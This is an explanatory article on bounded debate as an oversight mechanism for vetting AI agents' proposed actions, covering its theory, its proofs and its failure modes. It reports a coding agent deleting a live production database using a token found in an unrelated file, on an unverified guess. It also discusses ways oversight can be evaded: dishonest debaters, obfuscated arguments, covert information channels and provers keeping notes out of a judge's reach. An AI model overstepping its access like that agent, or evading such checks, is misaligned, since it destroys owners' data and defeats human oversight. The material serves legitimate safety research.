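# Bounded debate over proposed AI actions: how it works, when its decisions are reliable and how it fails

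## What a bounded debate over a proposed action is

A bounded debate is a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent may carry out a proposal, meaning an action it has put forward but not yet taken. One AI model, the proponent, argues for the action, and another, the critic, argues against it. A judge, which can be a person, a third model or an ordinary program, then decides whether the action goes ahead. The debate is bounded because the judge works under fixed limits on time and computation.

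The idea comes from AI safety research on how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisor or work much faster. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set it out at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a person who could not assess a system's work directly could still judge which of two such systems made the better argument about it. They mostly had the training of AI models in mind. Researchers have done far less work on using debate to vet single actions just before an agent takes them.

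### From request to verdict

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers never use, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do so, it used an API token it had found in an unrelated file, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. An API token is a digital key that lets one program send commands to another. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it. Railway later recovered the data, after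 about 30 hours of disruption.

Nobody debated that deletion, but suppose PocketOS had sent every such request through a bounded debate first. The two debaters below, their arguments, the judge and the judge's look-up are invented, but the facts they argue over come from published accounts.

The agent submits a command to delete a volume and gives as its reason that the volume's credentials no longer match. The system holds the command. The proponent argues that the agent has been working only in staging, that the volume has the staging volume's name, and that test data is easy to rebuild. The critic answers that the name doesn't identify the volume, because the production volume has the same one. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the two volumes did share a name. The critic adds that the token gives access to everything in the account and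 that the deletion can't be undone. Abdelwahab, of Railway, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that these last two points were true at the time.

The proponent replies that a deletion started in staging will stay in staging. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, questioned the real agent afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed this without verifying it. That statement is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but the guess was wrong. The critic answers that the command includes a volume ID but doesn't name an environment, so the judge should look up where the volume belongs. The judge does one look-up, finds the live database, and blocks the deletion. It could have approved the deletion if the volume had been test storage. If it had lacked access to the record, it could have escalated, which means passing the decision to a person or a more capable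 reviewer, here perhaps Crane.

The judge in this example doesn't need to know about credentials or the best way to repair a staging environment. It only has to read one record, but a sound decision depends on the critic asking for that record. If the critic had shared the agent's guess, it would have argued about how much work it would take to rebuild the test data, and the judge would have heard a debate on the wrong subject.

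PocketOS did not need a debate to avoid this, since a narrower token or a confirmation step would have prevented it. Railway has since made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Debate is more interesting where no fixed rule separates good proposals from bad ones. Deleting a volume, for example, is sometimes the right thing to do, depending on the details.

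### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

If the judge had approved the PocketOS deletion, that would have been a false approval, in which a harmful or wrong proposal goes ahead. The opposite mistake, a false block, would have occurred if the volume had been abandoned test storage and the critic's warning about production data had led the judge to stop a harmless clean-up. False blocks are easy to overlook because nothing breaks and the agent just doesn't finish its work. An operator who sees this happen often enough may switch the reviewer off.

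A debate is unresolved if it reaches a limit before the judge can decide, for instance because the look-up takes longer than the time allowed. A rule called the default then determines whether the system blocks the proposal, allows it or escalates it. The drawbacks of each option depend on the action and on how often debates go unresolved. The default matters even if the judge never makes a mistake, because it decides the cases the judge does not reach.

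How bad any of these outcomes is depends on the setting as well as on the debate. A false approval of the deletion means an interruption if the deletion can be undone within 48 hours, but it can mean permanent loss if there is no undo.

### The limits and what they save

Several different things can run out in a debate, and a designer can cap each of them separately.

| Bound | What it limits | What it saves |
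| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds | How many times each side may speak | The judge's attention |
| Words | The length of each statement | Reading time, and room for manipulation |
| Judge's checks | Look-ups, tests or documents the judge may consult | Expensive evidence and expert time |
| Computation | Processing by the debaters and the judge | Money and hardware |
| Clock time | The delay before a verdict is due | The agent's working time |
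| Repeated proposals | How often an agent may resubmit a blocked action | Protection against wearing the judge down |

The limit on words has a security purpose. Irving and colleagues worried that a capable model might manipulate a human judge through text alone. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so a manipulator restricted to short statements would need many of them, giving the opponent a chance to object.

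A debate that is easy to judge can still require a great deal of computation from the debaters. The 2018 scheme assumed that the honest debater could carry out a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols that reduce the honest debater's work to a feasible amount, under conditions specified in its proofs.

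The cap on repeated proposals is needed because each new debate gives the judge another chance to approve a harmful action by mistake. If a judge wrongly approves a certain harmful action 5% of the time, and its errors are independent from one debate to the next, an agent that can propose the action ten times will get it approved at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and an agent that rewords its proposal after each refusal could do better or worse than this. Assessing safety therefore requires knowing how many debates the agent can start as well as the judge's error rate per debate.

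### Why opposition might help a weak judge

In the simplest form of the 2018 game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The scheme rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical matter, which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

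"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, because each side picks the reply it thinks strongest and ignores the rest. The judge therefore never sees a full comparison of the two places' beaches, temperatures and prices. If both sides play well, that one line is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. A novice can count the score at the end of a Go game without understanding the moves.

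The same example shows how a bound can change the result. In the original game, the exchange ends when one side resigns because it sees no way to change the judge's mind with another statement, not when the judge feels sure. A judge who stopped after two statements would choose Bali, after three Alaska, and after four Bali again. If the expedited service is real, a limit of three statements produces the wrong answer even though nobody lied and the judge understood every statement. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the verdict is still changing at the end, the debate has not converged and its result deserves little trust.

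They also wanted debaters to be able to say that a question is too hard. For example, in a 100-move debate about a board game, Alice may claim that the game cannot be settled in that many moves. She and Bob then play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold on. If Bob has not won by move 100, Alice has made her case. Something similar could work for proposed actions. A debater who shows that the judge cannot establish the deciding fact has given a reason to escalate. But the judge must require debaters to show this, or pleading ignorance becomes an easy way to win.

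Debate might fail for several reasons. The judge may already believe the false claim and refuse to be persuaded otherwise. The right decision may depend on many weak considerations combined, so that debating one of them settles little. One debater may be stronger than the other and lie in ways the weaker one cannot refute.

In a debate over a proposed action, a critic with a fixed role has to oppose whatever the agent proposes, and it can defeat a good action only with a misleading objection. This makes the debate more likely to block good actions. In the 2018 game, by contrast, both agents choose what to defend and may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. Letting the critic concede would help, provided that it is penalized less for conceding a sound proposal than for losing the argument.

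### The experiment with hidden pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea without language in 2018, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of visible pixels. Only the two players saw the full image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in total. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The judge then picked whichever of the two named digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

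With six pixels chosen at random and no debate, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels, the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the classifier alone had ten digits to choose from, while the debate judge had only two. The experiment made up for this by playing out all nine possible lies for each image and giving the liar the win if any one of them worked.

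When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong, the honest player's success rate dropped to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In a debate over an action, the equivalent commitment would be for the proponent to state at the outset exactly what the command will do and why, so that it cannot switch to a new justification when the old one fails.

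The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues thought the rules were probably the cause. Players could uncover only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest player could not point at an empty spot where an 8 would need a stroke. Similarly, a critic of the PocketOS deletion could be right and argue well but have no way to prove its case if the rules kept it from showing the judge where the volume belonged.

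The experiment provides little evidence about language models, because each player was a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge. The result therefore applies to nearly the best possible play against a fixed judge, on a task where all the evidence was genuine.

### Discussion aimed at agreement

Much of the research that uses the word "debate" studies a different process. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a language model each propose an answer, read one another's reasoning and revise until they reach a common answer. The copies do not compete, and there is no outside judge to convince. This method did better than single-model methods on six reasoning and factual tasks.

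*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies in this area and found 151 distinct set-ups. In 52.3% of them the agents decide the answer jointly, often by majority vote, and in 39.1% a designated judge decides. Some of the designs are adversarial, such as a prosecution and a defence arguing over whether a news story is fake, so readers can't tell from the label "debate" alone which kind a study ran. Most of the work is on general knowledge, mathematics and other reasoning problems, where correctness is easy to score.

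If five copies of a model all assume that a deletion will affect only the staging environment, they can quickly agree to it. A critic that is rewarded only for finding a fault has a reason to check that assumption. It may still make the same assumption if it is another copy of the same model, and 81.5% of the set-ups in the survey ran debates between agents built on one model.

### Training on debates and debating before execution

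Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a source of training rewards. Two models argue over many questions, and training reinforces the behaviour that wins the judge's verdict, so the models get better at winning. If honest argument wins, they should become honest. A trained model can then answer questions without a debate. Since people cannot judge every training debate, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most debates in their place.

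This scheme is harder to apply to actions than to answers. An agent that operates a robot or a server can work out its next action only after it has taken the previous one, so the 2018 paper concludes that training would need one debate per action. It adds that the debates can stop once training ends.

A check before execution needs a debate for every proposal it covers, for as long as the agent is in use. If a 30-second debate preceded each command, an agent that issues 200 commands in an hour would spend an extra 100 minutes waiting. In practice, somebody has to decide which commands to debate, and the rule for choosing them can fail even if the debates are reliable. For example, a deletion that looks routine may never reach the judge.

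Errors also have different consequences in the two uses. During training, one wrong verdict is a single misleading signal among thousands, and the serious danger is a consistent weakness in the judge that the models learn to exploit. In a check, one false approval can be enough to cause a disaster. However, a check evaluates the actual action in its circumstances, which may be unlike anything the agent met in training. The argument that honesty wins applies to models that have trained at the game until they play it nearly as well as possible. Two ordinary models instructed to argue for and against a command have had no such training, so only tests can show whether honesty wins between them.

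Most of the evidence on debate concerns its use in training or on questions whose correct answers the researchers already knew. A proposed action seldom has a known correct answer. Whether it is acceptable depends on its consequences, the alternatives and what the system's owner would have wanted. Findings from debates over such questions apply best when the disagreement is about a fact the judge can check, such as which environment a volume belongs to, and less well when it is about whether a risk is worth taking.

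## Proofs that a few checks can settle a long debate

In the original argument for debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program and proved that a debate in front of it could settle every problem in PSPACE if both sides played perfectly. PSPACE is a class of problems from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a solution takes.

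A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible". PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the time it takes is exponential, doubling with each extra bit of input. These problems include finding perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of the system at any one moment stays small. By the theorem, a judge with only polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE by listening to a debate.

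The proof follows mostly from the structure of a debate. A judge alone can answer only the questions it can compute. If one debater offers it evidence, the judge can settle any question where convincing evidence exists and is easy to check. With a second debater, the question becomes whether the first has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer of "there is a move such that, whatever the reply...". Any problem in PSPACE can be written as a formula with a polynomial number of these layers, and the debaters play out that formula as a game.

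The theorem assumes perfect play and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. That is a lot to assume, because finding the winning move may take exponential time. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect trainable models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Ten exchanges and one check

The debaters can reduce a long computation to a short debate by repeatedly cutting it in half. The 2018 paper uses counting prime numbers as its example, but the method works just as well for a safety check.

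Suppose an agent proposes to delete 1,024 old storage volumes with one command. The agreed check is to go through the volumes in order, keeping a running count of those whose data somebody still needs. The deletion is acceptable if the final count is zero. At five minutes a volume, the full check would take a person about 85 hours. The proponent claims that the final count is zero, but volume 700 holds a customer's live bookings, so the true count is one.

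In each exchange, the proponent states the count at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the critic chooses the half that contains the error.

| Exchange | Steps in dispute | Proponent's claim | Critic's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–1,024 | Zero after step 512 | True, the error is later |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | Zero after step 768 | False, the error is earlier |
| 3 | 513–768 | Zero after step 640 | True, the error is later |
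| 4 | 641–768 | Zero after step 704 | False, the error is earlier |
| 5 | 641–704 | Zero after step 672 | True, the error is later |
| 6 | 673–704 | Zero after step 688 | True, the error is later |
| 7 | 689–704 | Zero after step 696 | True, the error is later |
| 8 | 697–704 | Zero after step 700 | False, the error is earlier |
| 9 | 697–700 | Zero after step 698 | True, the error is later |
| 10 | 699–700 | Zero after step 699 | True, the error is later |

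Only step 700 is left. The proponent has said that the count was zero both before and after it, which implies that nobody needs volume 700. The judge looks up that one volume, finds that someone does need it, and blocks the deletion.

The proponent could instead have admitted in the second exchange that the count was one after step 768. But it had already claimed a final count of zero, so the count would have to drop somewhere in the last 256 steps, and a running count never drops. The debate would then have narrowed to the step where the drop supposedly happened. Whatever the proponent claims along the way, the disputed stretch starts with a true statement and ends with a false one, so the same must hold for one of its halves. Enough halvings leave a single step that goes from a true statement to a false one. An honest proponent's counts are all correct, so every step passes the check, whichever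 halves the critic chooses.

Doubling the length of the check adds one exchange, so a check with a million steps takes 20 exchanges. But limiting the number of exchanges undoes the benefit fairly quickly. If the debate had to stop after six, 16 steps would still be in dispute, and the judge would have to look up all 16 or fall back on the default. The critic also has to be right in every exchange. If it wrongly says in the first exchange that the error is earlier, the debate moves into the first 512 volumes, where every step is sound, and the judge approves the deletion.

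### Making honesty affordable

The critic must know the true count at each midpoint to answer correctly, so it must have run the check itself. This is feasible for 1,024 steps but not for the exponentially long computations in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore asked in 2023 what debate can achieve when the honest side has only polynomial time. They call their answer doubly-efficient debate because the debaters' work stays feasible and the judge's work is much smaller.

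The model separates the check into a set of instructions, which may be in ordinary language, and an oracle, which returns answers without showing how it reached them. The oracle stands for human judgment, and also for search results, sensor readings or the output of other software. Both debaters and the judge can consult it. A debater does this by predicting what a person would say, using what it learned in training. The judge's queries take far more effort because a real person has to answer them, so the theorems count only those.

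Halving already works in this model, and the judge needs at most one human answer. But the judge must read a snapshot of the check's state at every exchange. In the volume example, the snapshot is one number. If the check carried forty pages of notes from step to step, the judge would have to read forty pages at each of the ten exchanges.

A second protocol avoids this. The proponent writes out the whole check, step by step. The critic names one step that it says is wrong and the earlier entries on which that step depends. The judge reads only those entries and redoes that step, asking a person at most one question. The volume debate then takes a single exchange, but the proponent has to write out 1,024 steps, nearly all of which the judge never reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this as debate with cross-examination, which in general also lets the participants question independent copies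 of a debater that can't see each other's answers. If the debater is a language model, making such a copy only requires running the model again without the earlier messages.

If a check takes T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to about T log T, which is little more than running the check once. The judge's time depends on the length of one question to the oracle and on log T. The number of human judgments does not grow with T.

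The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the proponent is honest, its record contains no false step for the opponent to find. If the proponent's conclusion is false, at least one entry in its record does not follow from the entries before it, and an honest critic finds that entry by running the check itself and comparing the results. A dishonest proponent with more computing power can choose where to put the error but can't avoid making one. The result requires the honest side to be able to redo every step, so the theorem doesn't cover obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find with the computation available.

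In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, people answer the judge's questions only during training. Once in use, the models still debate, but the system accepts the proponent's output unless the critic objects. Applied to proposed actions, this rule would approve any action the critic didn't object to.

### When human answers vary

People disagree, and one person may answer the same question differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues account for this by letting the oracle answer "yes" with some probability and draw a fresh answer each time. The proponent now claims that the check would approve with probability at least two thirds, whereas for a bad case the true probability is below one third.

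At each step, the proponent states the probability of a "yes". The two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds them and drops any whole part. The result is evenly distributed if either debater chooses at random, so neither can rig the draw alone. The proponent records a "yes" if the result is no greater than the stated probability. The critic can stop the debate at any step to contest the probability. The judge then puts that one question to many people and rules against the proponent if the share who answer "yes" is too far from the stated probability. If the critic never objects, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

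Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The proponent leaves one study out and estimates that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in it. When the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proponent wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

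However, small errors can add up over a long check. A proponent that misstates each of a thousand probabilities by a thousandth could shift the result substantially without making any one estimate look wrong. The theorem therefore requires a limit on the check's sensitivity, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call K. If no answer's probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of approval must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so debate saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Under this sensitivity limit, the honest side wins with probability at least three fifths, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability.

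The number of human answers is constant in that it doesn't grow with the length of the check, but it can still be large. The protocol has the judge draw 192d² ln 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. For K = 1, which is roughly the sensitivity of a check that only relays one human answer, that comes to about 20 million. Nobody tuned these constants for practical use, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified in the proof-checking language Lean has different ones. Still, the random theorem describes how the number of answers grows and shouldn't be used to estimate how many people a debate would need.

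*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that even when the verdict is correct, the proponent can shift its probabilities within the tolerance without losing the debate. The proponent can use the pattern of shifts to convey information about something the judge never asked about, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### How little the judge has to read

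The judge has to read as well as obtain human answers. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The count includes bits of both the original input and the debate, but not the debate's total length or the debaters' effort. The debaters again have unlimited computing power.

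The upper bound comes from the disputed-step idea. A check can be written as a circuit of m simple logic gates, each with two inputs. The proponent writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one gate as wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ m bits, and its claimed output and two inputs, which take one bit each. The total is log₂ m + 3 bits, or 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates.

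The same method works on the judge's own computation. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, the proponent can write out that computation and the critic can point to a mistake in it, so a simpler judge has to check only that spot. For every problem in PSPACE, the judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Conversely, any problem that debate can settle with so few bits is in PSPACE if the judge may have a reference table of polynomial size for each input length.

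A matching lower bound comes from counting the positions a judge could read. A judge that reads q bits, choosing each based on the ones before, has at most 2^q positions it could ever read. If the right answer can depend on any one of n input bits, those positions must include all n, so q is at least log₂ n. A judge that chooses at random and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

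For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. That figure is a lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the circuit, and a check with n² gates (a trillion for this input) could take up to 43 queries, which is still very few for an input of this size.

Someone setting limits on a debate can therefore keep the cap on the judge's checks almost flat as proposals get bigger, because doubling the evidence adds about one bit for the judge to read. The limits on the debaters' computation and on clock time still have to grow, because the proponent has to work out every gate. A bit also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of a person's time. One bit might record whether a server is switched on, and another whether a contract clause is enforceable, which could take a lawyer an afternoon to determine. In the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen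 and colleagues list debaters with limited computation and questions to human oracles among the open problems, so the logarithmic bound doesn't automatically carry over to the more realistic model from 2023.

### Doing without the critic

All these guarantees require at least one debater that is honest and able to carry out its role. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find the assumption of honesty particularly worrying because it depends on the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in every setting. They also point out that debate needs two models of equal ability, both with the right incentives.

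Theorists have long known how to check ordinary computations with one untrusted prover and no opponent. But their method turns the computation into algebra and tests it at points that don't correspond to any real input, and a person can't be asked about such points. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that no single-prover method gives short arguments in general for computations that query a random oracle, even if the judge can ask follow-up questions and only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

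In the volume check, one of the 1,024 volumes, number 700, decides the verdict. A judge who looks up 40 volumes at random will include it only about 4% of the time, so the critic helps by pointing the judge to it.

Some checks give the same verdict even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong, and Chen and colleagues call such computations robust. Suppose an agent wants to retire a security alert because most of its last 1,024 warnings were false alarms, and the verdict would stay the same even if 5% of the human assessments changed. To change the verdict, a lying prover has to falsify more than 51 assessments, and 40 random look-ups miss all of them at most about 13% of the time. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first seals all its answers with a cryptographic commitment, so that it can't change them later, and proves that the sealed answers lead to the claimed verdict.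 The judge then opens a random sample and checks it. If the computation tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, the sample has size 2/ε, however long the check is. Robustness is closely related to stability, the condition behind newer debate protocols, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a special case.

A judge can also stop a prover from adjusting its answers without sealing them cryptographically. When the prover is an AI model on the judge's own machine, the judge can save its state, ask about one answer, restore the saved state and ask about another. The prover can't fit its second reply to the first question because it has no memory of that question. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) built a protocol on this method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. They tested it with the kind of digit classifier that judged the hidden-pixel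 debates, on computations with up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) oracle calls. The judge needed a median of about 76 calls. It was faster than doing the computation directly only when the computation took about seven million calls or more, and this comparison leaves out a one-time preparation step. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind, which an agent with access to files may be able to do.

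Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for computations that aren't robust, but it requires the oracle's answers to be the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a single query at a random point will almost certainly expose a false set of answers. Any database can in principle be put into this form, but the judge needs a trustworthy way to evaluate the polynomial at points where the database has no record. It is hard to see how human judgment could be expressed as such a polynomial.

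*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another way around the impossibility, in which the oracle digitally signs its answers. The judge can then trust an answer that the prover passes on, without an honest opponent or a robust computation. This suits a database better than a person, because a human reviewer would still have to answer and sign every question in the check. The signatures would therefore save time only for the judge.

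These protocols make the critic unnecessary mainly when no single answer matters much. In safety checks on actions, one answer is often decisive, such as whether a database is live or a backup is missing. The critic remains hard to replace in those cases.

### What an action must look like

These theorems apply to a proposed action only if someone can express the question of whether it is acceptable as a computation whose smallest steps a person can judge. The volume deletion qualifies because it breaks down into 1,024 questions, each of which someone could answer in a few minutes. A proposal to move a database during business hours qualifies in part. A person can judge whether a backup exists, when somebody last tested it and how many customers are online. But whether a faster system is worth a 2% chance of an hour's outage is most of the original question, not a small step. It becomes a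 small step if the owner has set a threshold in advance, but then the owner has made the hard decision before the debate begins.

Writing a checklist for every kind of action would be impractical, so the 2023 paper lets the proponent supply its own plan, together with an argument that the plan will work. The agreed check is to confirm that each step of the argument is clearly correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems of this type arguably the most important for safety. However, the approach favours refusal, because a proposal counts as acceptable only if a step-by-step argument for it exists and the proponent can find it. An engineer with long experience may be right that a change is safe without being able to break that judgment into steps, in which case a debate that follows the protocol faithfully would produce a false block.

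The guarantee also covers only the question being checked. If the volume check includes whether anybody needs the data but not whether another system starts up from the volume, both debaters can play perfectly and the judge can still approve an action that causes an outage. The guarantee also assumes that debaters can predict human answers accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong. The theorems treat the oracle's answers as correct, so errors in human judgment carry over into the verdict.

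Finally, the proofs assume that the input stays the same, but a live system keeps changing. If a customer starts using volume 312 after the proponent has written out its record, deleting the volume can do harm even if the record was honest and the verdict sound. The operator would have to freeze the volumes during the debate, or check again for changes just before the command runs.

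## Arguments that cannot be refuted within the limits

In doubly-efficient debate, the critic finds a false step by redoing the whole check, but some arguments are too long for that. The critic may then be confident that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is false. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020). They found it while testing debate with human debaters and judges, and they had no solution to it.

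### One bad step in ten thousand

Suppose an agent has rewritten a company's billing program and proposes to start using the new version. The proponent argues in 10,000 steps that the new version will charge every customer correctly, and one of those steps is wrong. The critic has seen many similar rewrites and can tell that this one will fail, but neither it nor the proponent can find the wrong step. The judge has time to check 100 steps.

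Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, one of which is flawed, and the judge can check only 100. If the judge picks those steps at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. It would need to check 5,000 steps to have a 50% chance. The judge also learns almost nothing from finding no flaw in 100 checks, because a sound argument would always pass and this one passes 99% of the time. A judge who initially put the chance of a flaw at 50% should lower it only to 49.7%.

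The critic can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. As Barnes and Christiano point out, a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the argument is long and complicated, nearly every step the judge looks at is fine, and the proponent and critic disagree about whether a flaw is unlikely enough to ignore. A judge who approves in such cases will let the billing error through, and one who refuses will also block sound programs whenever the argument for them is long.

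The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and splits the claim into two parts, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false. If it could reliably identify a false part each time the range was split, it could factor the number, which neither debater can do.

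Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to work in practice. The honest debater could explain that a proof about the quick test is much easier to check than a claim about factors, so finding no mistake in the proof is stronger evidence. The physics questions in their experiments gave them more trouble. As far as they could tell, a debater could build a false argument that looked like an honest one for every question they had studied, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also unwieldy. They wrote out parts of two for comparison and already had about 30 claims with less than half of each expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim at the end of a branch to side with the honest debater on it. These findings come from a small group debating a few problems, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for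 the flaws.

### What limited debaters can establish

The problem comes from the limits on the debaters as much as from those on the judge. A critic with unlimited computation would find the bad step in the billing argument, and the judge would need to check only that step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the debaters are limited too, debate can establish only what they could verify with their own computation. In complexity theory terms, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a written proof that can be checked in polynomial time with some use of randomness. If the debaters can write out and check every step, debate adds little, because each can submit its full argument and a model that imitates a human judge can check it line by line.

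That leaves two kinds of argument that Barnes and Christiano would trust. One is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw. The other, like the review of false alarms, reaches a conclusion that only many flaws could overturn. If that conclusion were wrong, a random sample of the argument's steps would probably include a flaw.

An argument can be much longer than the reasoning behind it. A model may answer a question quickly by using patterns it learned in training, but an argument for a person has to spell everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) examines a two-stage debate meant to reduce this work. Suppose the model's reasoning takes 1,000 steps and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, so that a full explanation has a million steps. In the debate, the critic picks one step and the proponent explains only that one, so the proponent writes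 about 2,000 steps in total. But if exactly one of the original 1,000 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, the critic has to go through the explanations of all of them, and the debate no longer saves any work.

The same post suggests letting the critic test the proponent on similar problems in which the critic has secretly planted a solution. If the proponent fails, it probably can't solve problems of that kind, so there is no reason to trust its answers. This test works only in some cases.

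### Winning without finding the flaw

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) sets out rules that let a critic win without locating the error. The proponent, called the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true, and can make later estimates depend on whether earlier subclaims hold. The proponent then picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. It either bets that the critic's estimate for that subclaim is too high or too low, or lets the estimate stand.

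In the last round, the judge settles the bet by deciding whether the remaining subclaim is true. In earlier rounds, the critic's next estimates settle it. If the critic gave a claim a 20% chance and then gives its subclaims probabilities that imply a 90% chance, a proponent who bet that 20% was too low wins. The payoff is proportional to the size of the error, and whatever one side wins, the other loses.

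In the billing debate, the proponent might split its argument into 100 blocks of 100 steps. The critic doesn't know where the bad step is, so it gives each block a 99% chance of being sound and links the estimates so that together they imply exactly one flaw. The proponent picks a block, and the critic gives each step in it a 99.99% chance. This is consistent with the estimate for the block, so the proponent has no inconsistency to bet on. In the last round, the proponent can pick a step and bet that 99.99% is too low. It will win 0.0001 of the stake 9,999 times in 10,000 and lose 0.9999 of the stake the other time, so on average it gains nothing. Betting that 99.99% is too high is no better.

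If the program is sound and the critic denies it, an honest proponent can do better by betting against the critic's false estimates. The critic must eventually either estimate the parts truthfully, and so contradict itself, or keep denying some subclaim until the judge checks it. The proponent then wins the bet, and the stakes rise by a large enough factor each round for this win to outweigh any earlier losses.

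### Stable and unstable arguments

The honest proponent's win depends on a condition called stability. If every estimate for the subclaims is within some small number ε of the truth, the probability they imply for the main claim must be off by less than ε. The main theorem requires this error to be less than half of ε.

Suppose an agent wants to undo yesterday's software release because it has slowed down a website. Five independent measurements indicate that the release is the cause, and the agreed rule is that three are enough. All five are correct, but the critic gives each only a 95% chance of being correct. The probability that at least three are correct is then 99.9%. This argument is stable because errors of five percentage points in the individual estimates produce an error of only about a tenth of a point in the conclusion.

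Now suppose the agent wants to switch off an old server, which is safe only if none of five other systems depends on it. None does, but the critic again gives each system only a 95% chance of not depending on it. Multiplying these gives a 77% chance that the shutdown is safe, an error of 23 points. With 100 systems, the chance would be 0.6%. A dishonest critic could therefore call a harmless shutdown almost certainly harmful while being no more than five points out on any one system, and the honest proponent would gain little by betting against any single estimate.

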